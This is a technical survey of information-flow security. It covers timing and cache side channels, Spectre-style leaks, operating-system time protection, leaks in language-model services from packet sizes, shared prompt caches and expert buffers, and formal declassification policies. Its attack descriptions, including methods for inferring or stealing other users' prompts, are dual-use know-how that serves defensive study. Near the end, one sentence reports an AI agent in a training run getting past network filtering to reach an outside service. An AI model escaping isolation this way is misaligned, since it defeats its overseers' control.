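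Lampson called a channel *covert* if nobody intended it to carry information at all, such as a program's effect on the machine's load. Such a channel is noisy, but he pointed out that with a suitable code, any nonzero effect, however small, can transmit data reliably.

Lampson proposed that the customer decide in advance everything the program feeds into such channels, and that the operating system enforce the decision, for instance by slowing the program down or adding unnecessary disk traffic. This only works for channels that somebody has noticed, and Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find them all in a system of even moderate complexity.

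As researchers now use the terms, a covert channel has a sender who wants to communicate, while in a *side channel* an honest program leaks its secret by accident. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) treats the deliberate sender as the worst case. A programmer can remove a side channel by rewriting the honest program, but nobody can count on whoever wrote a Trojan horse to do the same, so the operating system or the hardware has to block a covert channel.

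### A password check that stops early

Suppose an eight-character password protects the salary table, and each character has 256 possible values. The program compares a typed password with the stored one from left to right and replies "wrong" at the first mismatch. An engineer can prove that the reply reveals only whether the whole guess is right. If attackers see only the reply, each wrong guess rules out one password, so they may need 256⁸ guesses, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹.

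The running time also reveals how many characters matched. The reply comes after one comparison if the first character is wrong, and after at least two if it is right. So 256 guesses are enough to find the first character, another 256 to find the second, and so on. For a password of *n* characters, the maximum number of guesses falls from 256^*n* to 256 × *n*, which is 2,048 when *n* is eight.

The engineer's proof is still correct, because its observation model included the reply but not the time it took. The programmer can fix the check by always comparing all eight characters before replying.

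### Kocher's timing attack

Ciphers also take slightly different times with different keys. Kocher's 1996 *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* showed that an attacker could use these times to recover an entire key, though one might expect them to reveal only a little, such as how many 1s the key contains.

RSA and Diffie-Hellman, two widely used methods of public-key cryptography, raise a number to a secret power. A simple program does this one bit of the secret exponent at a time. It squares a running value at each step, and also multiplies by the message if the bit is 1. How long a multiplication takes depends slightly on the numbers involved. For an exponent of *w* bits, the total time is

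*T* = *e* + *t*₀ + *t*₁ + … + *t*_{*w*−1},

where *t*ᵢ is the time for bit *i* and *e* is measurement error.

An attacker who knows the first few bits can guess the next one, calculate how long that step would take for each message, and subtract it from the measured total. The remaining times vary less from message to message if the guess is right, because the subtraction removes one source of variation, and more if it is wrong, because the subtraction adds unrelated variation. A wrong guess also ruins the predictions for every later step, so the attacker can notice the mistake and go back.

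Kocher tested his timing attack on a 120 MHz Pentium, where a multiplication took 1,168 microseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 12 microseconds. With 250 measurements, the comparison distinguished a correct step from an incorrect one 88.5% of the time.

Adding random delays gives limited protection, because the number of measurements an attacker needs grows only with the square of the noise. In Kocher's example, an attacker can break a system whose times have a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds with 1,000 measurements. Adding delays with a standard deviation of one second raises that to ten million, which he considered too small a safety margin. He recommended *blinding*, in which the program multiplies the message by a secret random number beforehand and corrects the result afterwards. The attacker doesn't know which numbers the program is multiplying, so can't predict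 how long any step will take.

### What constant-time programming forbids

Blinding relies on the algebra of particular ciphers. Programmers also developed general rules, known as *constant-time programming*. In the version summarised by Reineke (2026), in *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts*, a program must not:

- branch on a secret;
- use a secret to choose a memory address;
- give a secret to an instruction whose running time depends on the values it works on.

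The program may still take longer for a longer public message. Only secrets must make no difference.

The rule about addresses exists because of caches. A cache is a small, fast store for copies of recently used memory blocks. If a program looks up a table entry at a secret position, later reads from the same block are faster than reads from other blocks. With blocks of 32 bytes, an attacker who finds the right block learns all but the last five bits of the address. Reineke's example of a variable-time instruction is division on a processor that takes 32 cycles to divide, but only one cycle when the divisor is 0 or 1.

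These rules are stricter than the noninterference of earlier examples. The payroll program that taxes salaries above 5,000 at a higher rate was harmless when the clerk could see only `slips`, but it breaks the rule against branching on a secret. A programmer could replace the branch with arithmetic:

`over := (salary > 5000); tax := salary * (0.2 + 0.2 * over)`

Here `over` is 1 if the comparison is true and 0 if it is false. The program now runs the same instructions for every salary, if the compiler doesn't turn the comparison back into a branch. The chip must also multiply in a fixed time.

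Constant-time programming is in effect noninterference with branches, memory addresses and the inputs of slow instructions added to the low outputs. Existing methods for checking noninterference therefore still apply. For instance, the tool ct-verif checks the constant-time rules by self-composition.

### Spectre and speculative execution

The constant-time rules constrain the instructions on the path a program takes. Modern processors also run instructions that turn out not to be on that path. If a branch depends on data that hasn't arrived yet, the processor predicts the result and carries on, which is called speculative execution. When the prediction is wrong, the processor undoes the changes to memory and registers, but at least some of the changes to the caches remain.

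The Spectre attacks, which became public in January 2018, exploit those remains. Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues (2020), in *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation*, illustrate the basic version with a program like this:

`if y < size then (x := A[y]; z := B[x * 64])`

The array `A` has `size` entries, all public, and a secret is stored beyond its end. If the public input `y` is too large, the program as written fails its bounds check and reads nothing. But a processor that predicts the check will succeed may read the secret into `x` and then read `B` at a position that depends on `x`. It discards both values, but the block of `B` that it read stays in the cache, and the block's position reveals information about the secret.

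This program obeys the constant-time rules on every path it can logically take, but the older model left out instructions whose results the processor throws away. Guarnieri and colleagues report that the weakness affects all modern general-purpose processors.

One repair is to insert barriers, instructions that stop the processor from running ahead until it knows the result of a test. Barriers slow programs down, so compilers try to insert only the necessary ones. To judge whether they succeed, *SPECTECTOR* (Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues, 2018) defines *speculative noninterference*. A program has this property if any two starting memories that agree on all public data, and give the attacker the same observations under ordinary execution, also give the same observations under speculative execution.

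The condition covers only the leaks that speculation adds. A program that branches on a secret during normal execution can still satisfy it, so cryptographic code needs both this condition and the constant-time rules. The SPECTECTOR team used their tool to find subtle leaks in how major compilers placed Spectre countermeasures. According to *Detecting speculative leaks with compositional semantics* (2026), a successful check proves a program secure against the speculative behaviour that the tool models. Processors predict more than branches, such as where a function will return to, and each kind of prediction needs its own model.

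### Clock speed and prefetching

Constant-time reasoning usually counts processor cycles and assumes that data doesn't affect how long a cycle lasts. But many processors lower their clock speed when they approach a power or heat limit, and their power use depends slightly on the values they process. *Hertzbleed* (Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues, 2022) showed that, as a result, the same instructions on Intel and AMD processors can take different amounts of real time with different data, even when the cycle count is the same.

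The Hertzbleed attack recovered keys remotely from constant-time implementations of SIKE, a key-exchange method that was then a candidate for resisting quantum computers. Measuring power had previously required special access to the machine, but because the processor's clock speed varies with its power use, attackers could observe power indirectly with a timer. Developers repaired the SIKE libraries by rejecting the inputs that made power use depend strongly on the key. Turning off the feature that raises clock speed under load also hides the effect in most cases, but it slows down everything on the machine.

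In *GoFetch* (2024), Chen, Wang and colleagues examined prefetchers, which load data into the cache before a program uses it. Most prefetchers predict what to load from patterns in the addresses a program has used. One on Apple's M-series chips also uses the data itself: if a value in memory resembles an address, the prefetcher may load whatever is stored there. A constant-time program never uses a secret as an address, but this prefetcher can do so anyway. Chen and colleagues recovered keys from constant-time implementations of RSA, Diffie-Hellman and two post-quantum schemes.

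The fix depends on the chip. On the M3, setting the data-independent timing bit turns the prefetcher off. The bit doesn't do this on the M1 and M2, so programmers on those chips have to use blinding or run cryptographic code on the slower cores, where this prefetcher isn't active.

### Contracts between hardware and software

Manufacturers' manuals describe what each instruction computes but traditionally not what its timing reveals. A *hardware-software contract* specifies the latter, for example "every division reveals its divisor". Following a program through the contract, instruction by instruction, gives a list of revealed values called a contract trace. In the definition that Guarnieri and colleagues gave in 2020, a chip satisfies a contract if, for every program and any two starting states σ and σ′:

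if contract(σ) = contract(σ′), then hardware(σ) = hardware(σ′).

Here hardware(σ) is everything the attacker can observe on the chip during the run. The programmer separately proves that the contract trace is the same for every secret, so the attacker observes the same thing for every secret.

Under the example contract, division reveals only the divisor, so a payroll program may calculate `salary / 12` but not `budget / salary`, which would reveal the salary. The programmer doesn't need to know how the chip divides. The bridging argument assumed that the observation model was complete, which is an assumption about the world. A contract turns part of that assumption into an artifact property of the chip, which somebody can try to prove.

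Contracts also show whether hardware or software must prevent speculative leaks. Guarnieri and colleagues proved that a simple processor that never speculates satisfies a contract revealing only the branches and addresses on the program's real path. Speculative processors satisfy only a weaker contract that also reveals the branches and addresses on mispredicted paths, which leaves programmers with more to check. Several proposed hardware defences protect data outside the region that an untrusted program may read, but they don't make traditional constant-time code safe, because speculation can still leak a secret that the program has already loaded legitimately.

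By 2026, according to Reineke, researchers had verified contracts for small open-source processors such as DarkRISCV, Sodor and Ibex, and for a simple design that executes instructions out of order. Their methods don't scale to complex commercial chips, whose designs are also usually secret. Researchers instead test these chips by running many programs on pairs of inputs that the contract treats as indistinguishable, and looking for a pair that the chip handles differently. These tests have found previously unknown speculative leaks in Intel and AMD processors.

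Arm and Intel now offer modes, called DIT and DOIT respectively, in which they guarantee that the timing of certain instructions doesn't depend on the data they process. The Zkt extension to RISC-V, an open instruction set, provides the same guarantee for certain instructions without a special mode. None of these guarantees rules out timing differences caused by speculation, and Reineke calls it an open problem to state them precisely as contracts.

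Chips with the same instruction set can differ in their timing behavior. Austa, Mühlberg and Dricot (2025), in *Systematic Assessment of Cache Timing Vulnerabilities on RISC-V Processors*, ran one benchmark on three commercial RISC-V processors. The T-Head C910 showed more distinct types of timing than the two SiFive cores, which suggests that code running on it is exposed to more sources of leakage.

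### Time protection in operating systems

A programmer's care with the salary code doesn't help if a Trojan horse in the officer's software signals to the clerk's software through a shared cache. When the officer's program pushes the clerk's data out of the cache, the clerk's program runs more slowly on its next turn. seL4's original information-flow proof doesn't rule this out. Ge (2018), in *Time Protection*, proposed that operating systems should prevent it in the same way that they keep programs out of each other's memory. The mechanism has three parts:

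- **Partitioning.** The kernel allocates memory so that programs in different security domains use different parts of the large caches.
- **Flushing.** The smaller caches and predictors inside each core can't be divided, so the kernel resets them whenever it switches domains.
- **Padding.** A reset takes longer if the previous program changed more data, so the kernel waits until a fixed time before starting the next program.

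Intel-type and Arm processors turned out to have no way to reset some of the state inside a core. Wistoff and colleagues have since added an instruction, `fence.t`, to an open-source RISC-V core. The instruction resets all of the state inside the core and also does the padding. Buckley and colleagues report that it increased the chip's area by 0.4%.

Permitted communication in one direction can also leak information in the other. The clerk might send addresses to the officer through shared memory, with nothing allowed to flow back. When the officer's program reads the addresses, it changes the cache, and the clerk's program can detect the change. The kernel can avoid this by copying the data between separate areas of memory, but *Where are we with Time Protection?* (Sison, 2026) reports an overhead of about 19–34% per page of memory. The seL4 team is now working with a RISC-V platform that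 can divide its largest cache flexibly and reset one part at a time.

Proving that time protection works is hard because nobody outside the manufacturer knows exactly how a processor orders its memory accesses. Buckley and colleagues get around this by calculating the set of all addresses that a domain might access and requiring that set to stay inside the domain's partition. They then prove the timing property for every possible sequence of accesses within the set.

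This proof is not yet complete for seL4, and *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) describes the work as ongoing. Tracking the touched addresses had broken the existing proofs in more than 685 places beyond those already repaired, and the team changed its approach. Liang (2025) demonstrated a proof method for the C code on a small part of the kernel and argued that it would scale to the rest. The model used by Buckley and colleagues assumes a single core that runs one thread at a time and excludes power, heat and other physical channels.

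### Limits on the rate of a channel

For customers who can accept some leakage, Lampson mentioned the less demanding option of limiting how much information a covert channel can carry. The US Department of Defense adopted this approach in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), known as the Orange Book. Under its guidelines, bandwidths below one bit per second were acceptable in most settings, and those above 100 bits per second were considered high. The guidelines also recommended that systems be able to record the use of channels faster than one bit every ten seconds.

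The same rate has very different consequences for different secrets:

| Secret | Size | At 100 bits per second | At 1 bit per second | At 1 bit per 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a monthly salary below 10,000 | 14 bits | 0.14 seconds | 14 seconds | 2 minutes 20 seconds |
| an encryption key | 128 bits | 1.3 seconds | about 2 minutes | about 21 minutes |
| an archive of one gigabyte | 8 billion bits | 2.5 years | 250 years | 2,500 years |

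A limit of one bit per second is adequate for the archive if its contents matter only in bulk, but it doesn't protect a key, which can leak in two minutes. If the archive is encrypted with that key and the attacker already has a copy, leaking the key exposes the whole gigabyte.

A rate limit can protect a short secret that expires quickly. Suppose a system replaces a random 128-bit key every ten seconds and erases the old one. If an attacker can receive at most ten bits in that time, they can distinguish at most 2¹⁰ outcomes, so their chance of guessing the key rises from 2⁻¹²⁸ to at most 2⁻¹¹⁸, by the same reasoning as for termination leaks.

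The limit on how fast the channel can carry data has to hold for the best code any sender could devise. Measuring how fast a known attack sends data shows only that the channel can carry data at least that fast.

### Does the list of channels ever end?

One could object that this history has no natural end, because each time a repair extended the observation model, researchers found a leak outside it. A proof can show that a system is secure relative to a model, but not that the model includes everything a physical machine reveals. Lampson thought the number of channels was finite, but this doesn't help an engineer who can't know when the list is complete.

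The objection is correct about proofs, but the failures were not all of the same kind. Spectre and GoFetch work through changes in the cache, which the attacker in a typical contract can already see. If Apple had tried to prove that its circuit revealed only the branches and addresses on a program's real path, the prefetcher would have made the proof fail, even if nobody had thought of prefetchers as a danger. For leaks like these, engineers need a proof about the whole circuit rather than a list of every channel in advance. So far, such proofs exist only for small processors.

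Such a proof would not have ruled out Hertzbleed. An attacker model that records what happens in each cycle doesn't include how long the cycle lasts, so a chip can satisfy the contract and still leak through its clock speed. Someone had to study real hardware to find that omission. Researchers have since verified a contract for power use on the Ibex core, but that proof also covers only the power model they chose.

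A proof relative to a model still helps the payroll firm decide what else to protect. If the proof covers every cycle of the circuit, an attacker has to measure something else, such as power, heat, radio emissions or clock speed. The firm can make most of those measurements much harder by running the salary program on a separate machine in a locked room. It can hide differences in clock speed by releasing the results at fixed times, as long as the work always finishes before then.

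## What leaks from language-model services around the model's answers?

The payroll firm can lock its own machine in a room, but it can't lock up a language model that runs on another company's computers. Suppose the officer asks an online service to draft a letter about Ada's pay rise while a stranger uses the same service. The firm wants the stranger to learn nothing about the letter.

Most models don't themselves leak the firm's prompts to other users. A model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, define a function that takes one prompt and returns probabilities for the next token. The officer's prompt isn't used to calculate the stranger's answer, so noninterference between users holds trivially. But the service also includes software that sends answers over the internet, stores computed results for reuse and processes many customers' requests together, and all of these can carry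 information between people.

### Packets that carry an answer

Chat services usually send each token as soon as the model produces it, so that the user can start reading. The usual encryption methods hide the text in a packet but not its length, because they add a constant number of bytes. If that constant is 100, a reply that begins "Her salary is" produces packets of 103, 107 and 103 bytes (each space belongs to the token after it). Anyone who can watch the connection, such as an internet provider or the owner of a café's wireless network, can record the size and time of each packet. The company running the chat service would like these to be the same for every prompt and answer, which is a form of noninterference that streaming violates.

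Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, used the sizes to reconstruct answers. They listed 11 of 16 services as vulnerable, including ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude. Many different answers can have the same token lengths. For example, there are nearly 800,000 ways to complete "She has a … and a …" with a four-letter noun and a five-letter one. But some answers are much more likely than others, and chatbots reuse stock phrases, so Weiss and colleagues trained language models on more than 500,000 GPT-4 answers to turn sequences of lengths back into text.

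On 10,000 new answers, their reconstruction captured the topic of the first sentence 54.5% of the time and the topic of the whole answer 38% of the time. They judged topic matches by a similarity score with a generous threshold, so a sentence about alcohol and sleep counted as a match for one about alcohol and the liver. The reconstruction reproduced only 14% of first sentences exactly. On real network traffic, the success rate for first sentences ranged from 53% for OpenAI's marketplace of custom chatbots to 18% for its programming interface, which sent tokens in pairs.

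Sending several tokens at once obscures their individual lengths, but the pattern of packet sizes and times can still show what a conversation is about. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested this on 28 models. The researchers took 100 phrasings of a question about whether money laundering is legal, sent each one 100 times, and mixed them with 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering conversations using only packet sizes and times, and tested them on phrasings left out of training.

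For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier's average precision was above 97%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Average precision is the share of flagged conversations that are on the topic, averaged over stricter and looser settings of the classifier. It was still 99% for two of Alibaba's models that sent about four tokens at a time.

Someone searching for one conversation in 10,000 needs much greater accuracy. McDonald and Bar Or project that for 17 models, an observer could find 5–20% of the target conversations without any false alarms. This projection depends on a very low false-alarm rate. When targets are that rare, a classifier that catches half of them and raises one false alarm in every 2,300 ordinary conversations will be correct in only about a tenth of its alarms. McDonald and Bar Or collected fewer than 12,000 ordinary conversations per model, too few to show that the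 false-alarm rate is low enough, and they advise a conservative reading.

They began notifying providers in June 2025. By November, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft had deployed defences, while some other providers had declined and several had not responded. OpenAI and Microsoft now add text of random length to each packet, as Cloudflare did after the 2024 attack. McDonald and Bar Or measured the effect of this and two other defences on GPT-4o mini, which was unusually hard to protect:

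| Defence | Average precision before | Average precision after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | larger packets |
| sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | text arrives in bursts |
| fake packets at random intervals | 98.1% | 93.3% | two to three times the traffic |

Sending five tokens at a time worked much better for most of the other models they tried. But none of these defences restores noninterference, because the packets still depend on the answer. To restore it, a service would have to send every answer in the same number of equal-sized packets, at fixed intervals. If the service allows up to 4,000 tokens, a 300-token answer would then need more than 13 times as many packets as it does now. A service could instead reveal only the answer's length, but that can leak information too. McDonald and Bar Or cite researchers who inferred a translation's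 target language from its token count.

### Shared prompt caches

Before a model can answer, the service has to process the whole prompt. Many prompts begin with the same text, such as a long set of instructions, so services store the intermediate results for that text and reuse them to reply sooner when another prompt begins the same way. If all customers share this cache, a fast reply to a prompt that a customer has never sent before suggests that somebody else has sent it. The service then can't claim that a customer's waiting time doesn't depend on other customers' earlier prompts.

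For *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Gu, Li and colleagues looked for such caches at 17 providers in September and October 2024. Their audit is a randomised experiment of the kind that Tschantz and colleagues recommend for systems whose code is secret. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters up to 25 times. A second account then sent a prompt with the same first 95% and measured how long the first token of the reply took. For comparison, it also timed prompts that nobody had sent before. Gu and colleagues took 250 timings of each kind and reported a cache only if chance would produce so large a difference less than once in 100 million tests.

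Gu and colleagues found caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache among all customers. OpenAI shared one this widely only for a model that converts text into lists of numbers. OpenAI's and Anthropic's chat models shared a cache only within each customer organisation, as both companies' documentation stated. The researchers informed the providers in October 2024, and at least five made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations.

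The nine negative results don't prove that those providers had no cache. DeepSeek had one and reported in its replies how many tokens came from it, but the audit found no difference in timing.

A stranger can confirm a guess through a shared cache more easily than they can read an unknown prompt. Gu and colleagues tried to extract prompts one token at a time and failed, because they couldn't reliably detect a single extra cached token and because each guess they sent was also cached and could spoil the next measurement. They suggest that standard forms with a few private blanks may be easier targets. Suppose the officer's prompt begins with Ada's salary and continues with 3,000 tokens of instructions that the stranger knows. A wrong guess matches almost none of the stored prompt, while the right guess matches all of it, so the stranger can try each plausible salary in turn.

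Giving each user a separate cache closes this channel. Gu and colleagues expect this to keep most of the speed gained from caching, because different users rarely send long prompts that begin alike, but they didn't measure how much would be lost. A provider could also delay fast replies until they look like slow ones, which would still save computation but make users wait. Sharing a cache only within an organisation protects the firm from strangers but leaves the officer exposed to a clerk who uses the same account. Gu and colleagues suggest that a company can set up separate organisations for different groups of employees.

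### Requests in the same batch

Graphics processors work most efficiently on many requests at once, so services group requests from different customers into batches. The firm needs the stranger's answers to be the same whatever else is in the batch. The answers can differ even when each request is mathematically separate in the model.

One reason is that computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Software for graphics processors often sets the order to suit the batch size, which depends on how busy the service is. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identifies this as the main reason services give varying answers to the same prompt even when they always choose the most likely token.

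Removing the other customers' requests can change the stranger's answer, so this is interference under Goguen and Meseguer's definition. The payroll label with a command counter fails the definition for the same reason. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, says that the change in the answer is not a leak of information between requests, since what matters is the size of the batch.

The remedy is *batch-invariant* software, which adds numbers in the same order for every batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives an overhead of 34% for this in SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's version. A service could also stop grouping requests, but Gond, Kamath and colleagues note in *LLM-42* (2026) that this severely reduces its output. They found that if one of 11 requests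 in a batch needs a repeatable answer, switching to batch-invariant software slows the whole batch by 56%. They suggest this slowdown may be why services rarely use such software outside debugging and verification.

Their own method runs the fast software first, then checks the tokens and repairs any that differ from the repeatable answer. *MarginGate* (2026) proposes checking only the tokens most likely to change. These methods aim to make the text independent of the batch, but repairs take time, so the stranger might still learn something from the delay. *CoRun* (August 2026) reported that vLLM, another widely used program, did not enforce repeatable outputs by default but offered batch-invariant execution as an option.

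Other shortcuts leak the content of a request. To save time, services often round the numbers inside a model to evenly spaced values. If the software sets the spacing by the largest number in the batch, the officer's prompt affects how the software rounds the stranger's numbers. For example, it rounds 0.34 to 0.3 when the spacing is 0.1, but to 0.4 if a large number in the officer's request widens the spacing to 0.2.

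*Quantamination* (2026) demonstrates an attack that uses such differences to recover another user's tokens with 99.6–100% accuracy. The attacker must share a batch with the victim and see the probability of the most likely token. Choosing the spacing separately for each token closes this channel completely, and many serving programs already do this because it is more accurate and efficient.

### Competition for experts

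In a *mixture-of-experts* model, each token passes through only some of the model's sub-networks, called experts. Some of these models are designed to limit how many tokens each expert can accept from a batch, so one user's tokens can displace another's.

Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, used a limit on how many tokens each expert can accept to change another user's answer. They filled an expert with tokens from seven prompts of their own, and the model's most likely answer to "1+1=" changed from 2 to 1. They had to add the limit to Mixtral, an open model that doesn't have one by default. The attack failed once each expert could accept half the tokens in the batch.

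Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, showed a similar way to read a prompt. In the model they attacked, each expert takes the highest-scoring tokens from the whole batch, and position in the batch breaks ties. The attacker fills the expert until it has one place left, then submits a guess at the victim's next token. If the guess is right, the two tokens tie and the earlier one gets the place. The attacker sends the batch twice, swapping the order of the guess and the victim's message, and checks whether the expert processed the guess only when it came first.

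The attack recovered 996 of 1,000 common English words on the first two layers of a modified Mixtral, using about 100 queries to the target model per letter. Yona and colleagues call the attacker's assumed powers unrealistic. The attacker has a copy of the model, controls the order of the batch, and can have the service process the victim's message repeatedly. The attacker must also consider up to 2^(*DN*) routes through a model with *D* layers of *N* experts. Two layers of eight experts give 65,536 routes, but 32 such layers would give about 10⁷⁷.

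The dependence disappears if the software assigns each user's tokens to experts without regard to anyone else's. Hayes and colleagues confirmed that their attack fails when experts have no limit on how many tokens they accept, although such limits save memory and computation. Shuffling the batch also stopped the attack in their tests, but they say it doesn't guarantee protection.

### Running the model in-house

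The payroll firm can keep strangers out of the cache and the batch by running a model on its own machine, though it will pay for the hardware even when it sits idle. The officer and the clerk will still share both unless the firm separates their requests, and anyone watching the office network can still record the packets. The firm also has to know every route out of the machine. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that in September 2026 an AI agent in an OpenAI training run got past network filtering and reached an outside service through a channel that the isolation had not closed.

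## What can be guaranteed when some release is allowed?

Suppose a password protects the payroll firm's salary table. The login program compares whatever somebody types with the stored password:

`reply := (guess = password)`

Here `password` is high, while `guess` and `reply` are low. If the guess is "heron", the reply is "yes" when the password is "heron" and "no" otherwise, so the program violates noninterference. No redesign can fix this, because a login program is useless if its reply doesn't depend on the password. In *Declassification*, Sabelfeld and Sands also describe a program that reveals information once a customer has paid for it.

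Researchers have weakened noninterference in two main ways. One is to specify which releases are allowed and require that nothing else gets out. The other is to measure how much a release helps an attacker and set a limit on that.

### What, who, where and when

Sabelfeld and Sands sorted declassification policies by the question that each one answers:

- *What* may the program release? For example, a shop may record four digits of a customer's card number in its log.
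- *Who* controls the release? In one scheme, each piece of data has a label that names its owner, and only the owner may release it.
- *Where* does the release happen? It may happen only at marked points in the code, as in gradual release, or only through a particular component.
- *When* does it happen? In an online auction described by Li and Zhang (2021), in *Towards a General-Purpose Dynamic Information Flow Policy*, each bid is secret during the bidding and public afterwards.

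A policy that answers only one of these questions can leave a gap. If the shop's policy covers only what it records, an attacker who can choose the digits might ask for a different four with each purchase and have all 16 after four purchases. *Robust declassification* is a "who" policy under which an attacker who interferes with the program learns no more than one who only watches.

### Delimited release

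Sabelfeld and Myers introduced a "what" policy called *delimited release* in *A Model for Delimited Information Release*. The programmer marks the expressions that the program may release, *e*₁ to *e*ₙ. Write σ(*e*) for the value of *e* in memory σ. A program *c* satisfies delimited release if, for all memories σ₁ and σ₂:

if σ₁ ~ σ₂, and σ₁(*e*ᵢ) = σ₂(*e*ᵢ) for every *i*, and *c* turns σ₁ into σ₁′ and σ₂ into σ₂′, then σ₁′ ~ σ₂′.

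This is Smith's definition of noninterference with one more condition. It compares two runs only if the marked expressions have the same values at the start of both.

Suppose Ada earns 5,200 and her colleague Ben earns 3,000, and the firm allows the program to publish their average:

`average := declassify((ada + ben) / 2)`

This satisfies delimited release, because two runs that start with the same average publish the same number. But a dishonest programmer could add one assignment:

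`ben := ada; average := declassify((ada + ben) / 2)`

The program now publishes Ada's salary as the "average". Comparing this run with one in which the two initial salaries are swapped exposes the leak. The average is 4,100 at the start of both runs, but the first publishes 5,200 and the second 3,000, so the program violates delimited release.

A similar "what" policy, *delimited non-disclosure*, accepts the dishonest program. Lux and Mantel explain in *Declassification with Explicit Reference Points* that this policy allows the program to release whatever value the marked expression has when the program evaluates it. By then, the program has moved Ada's salary into both halves of the sum. The program therefore obeys a policy that appears to release only the average.

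Using the starting values can also make delimited release reject a harmless program. This happens if the program begins by reading the salaries from an input channel, because the variables don't hold the salaries at the start. Lux and Mantel let the policy specify the point in the program at which the values are taken, and they recommend the earliest point at which the values to be released exist.

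Delimited release also accepts some programs that leak. The program `l := h; l := declassify(h)` copies the secret before the step meant to release it, which matters if a customer has to pay between the two steps. *Localized Delimited Release* (Askarov and Sabelfeld, 2007) limits both what is released and where in the program, by requiring that two runs look the same until the program reaches a release that distinguishes them.

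Another example, from Sabelfeld and Sands, involves a hash function, which turns a password into a scrambled value that is hard to reverse:

`l := declassify(hash(password)); if unique(password) then l := password`

Here `unique` is true if no other password has the same hash. The policy allows the program to release only the hash, but the program often releases the password as well. The program still satisfies delimited release because any two runs with the same hash either have the same password or skip the last assignment. Like the knowledge definitions, delimited release assumes a perfect reasoner, who could reverse the hash anyway.

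Policies can combine several dimensions. In *Expressive Declassification Policies and Modular Static Enforcement*, Banerjee, Naumann and Rosenberg describe a clinic that may send a patient's diagnosis to an insurer, but not the doctor's notes. The diagnosis must come from the latest confirmed record, the system must have checked the credentials of the people on both sides, and the program must first write an entry in an audit log. Their method checks most of the program with a type system and needs a separate proof only for the steps that release information.

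Repeated releases are harder to control. *Dimensions of Declassification in Theory and Practice* (Sabelfeld, 2009) describes an electronic wallet in which each attempted purchase reveals whether the balance covers the price. An attacker who sets the prices at 128, 64, 32 and so on down to 1 can find any balance from 0 to 255 in eight attempts. With a balance of 200, the purchases at 128, 64 and 8 succeed, and those prices add up to 200. Delimited release rejects a program that does this, because the purchases change the balance between tests. But a legitimate wallet also has to allow many purchases, and Banerjee and colleagues point out that these could eventually reveal the whole balance. They suggest defining what may be released in each session, but leave the details to future work.

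### Release through a named component

A "where" policy can require every release to pass through a particular component. Rushby gives the example of a device that encrypts messages before they go out on a network. Messages arrive in readable form on its red side and leave from its black side. The body of each message goes through an encryption unit. The header must stay readable for the network to deliver the message, so it goes through a separate unit called the bypass. Information may pass from red to black only through these two units.

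This policy is *intransitive* because red may influence the bypass and the bypass may influence black, but red may not influence black directly. Goguen and Meseguer's 1982 test can't express this. It removes all of red's commands, including those that supplied the headers, so the device fails the test even when it works as intended.

Haigh and Young's definition, which Rushby adopted, keeps a command if a chain of permitted influences could carry its effects to the observer. To find these commands, work backwards through the history with a set of users that at first contains only the observer. Keep a command if its user may influence someone in the set, then add that user to the set. Suppose the payroll officer may influence a reviewer and the reviewer may influence the clerk, but the officer may not influence the clerk directly:

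(officer, set Ada's salary to 5,200), (reviewer, publish a pay notice), (officer, raise Ada's salary by 300)

When the clerk is the observer, the raise is removed because the officer may not influence the clerk directly. The notice stays, which adds the reviewer to the set. The officer's first command also stays, because the officer may influence the reviewer. The clerk's screen may therefore depend on the 5,200 but not on the raise.

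Van der Meyden objects that, in the example of the two departments and their press officers, this definition lets the reporter learn which department acted first. If both departments act and then both press officers make statements, the backward method keeps all four commands in their original order. Reversing the order in which the departments acted gives a different list, so the definition allows the reporter to see a difference.

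van der Meyden (2007), in *A comparison of semantic models for intransitive noninterference*, describes a stricter definition, *TA-security*, which tracks what each user could have been told. Every user has a record, which starts empty. Suppose user *v* issues command *a*. If *v* may influence *u*, then *u*'s record changes from *r*ᵤ to

(*r*ᵤ, *r*ᵥ, *a*),

where *r*ᵥ is *v*'s record just before the command. Otherwise *u*'s record stays the same. TA-security requires that what a user sees depend only on that user's record. Each press officer's record contains only their own department's action, so the reporter's record is the same whichever department acted first. The reporter must therefore see the same thing in both cases.

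Neither definition restricts what the named component passes on. Rushby notes that specifying what the encryption unit and the bypass must do is a separate problem. A bypass that copied the entire message into the header would satisfy the policy.

### Measuring a leak

Instead of listing permitted releases, an engineer can measure how much they help an attacker. Smith, in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, considers an attacker who gets one guess at the secret. Before seeing any output, the attacker does best to guess the most likely secret, so the *prior guessing probability* is

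*V* = max_*h* P(*h*).

After seeing an output *o*, the attacker guesses the secret that is then most likely. Averaged over the outputs, the *posterior guessing probability* is

*V*′ = Σ_*o* max_*h* P(*o* | *h*) P(*h*).

The *min-entropy leakage* is log₂(*V*′/*V*), the number of times the output doubles the attacker's chance. If the program is deterministic and has *m* possible outputs, and all *N* secrets are equally likely, *V* is 1/*N* and *V*′ is *m*/*N*, so the leakage is log₂ *m* bits.

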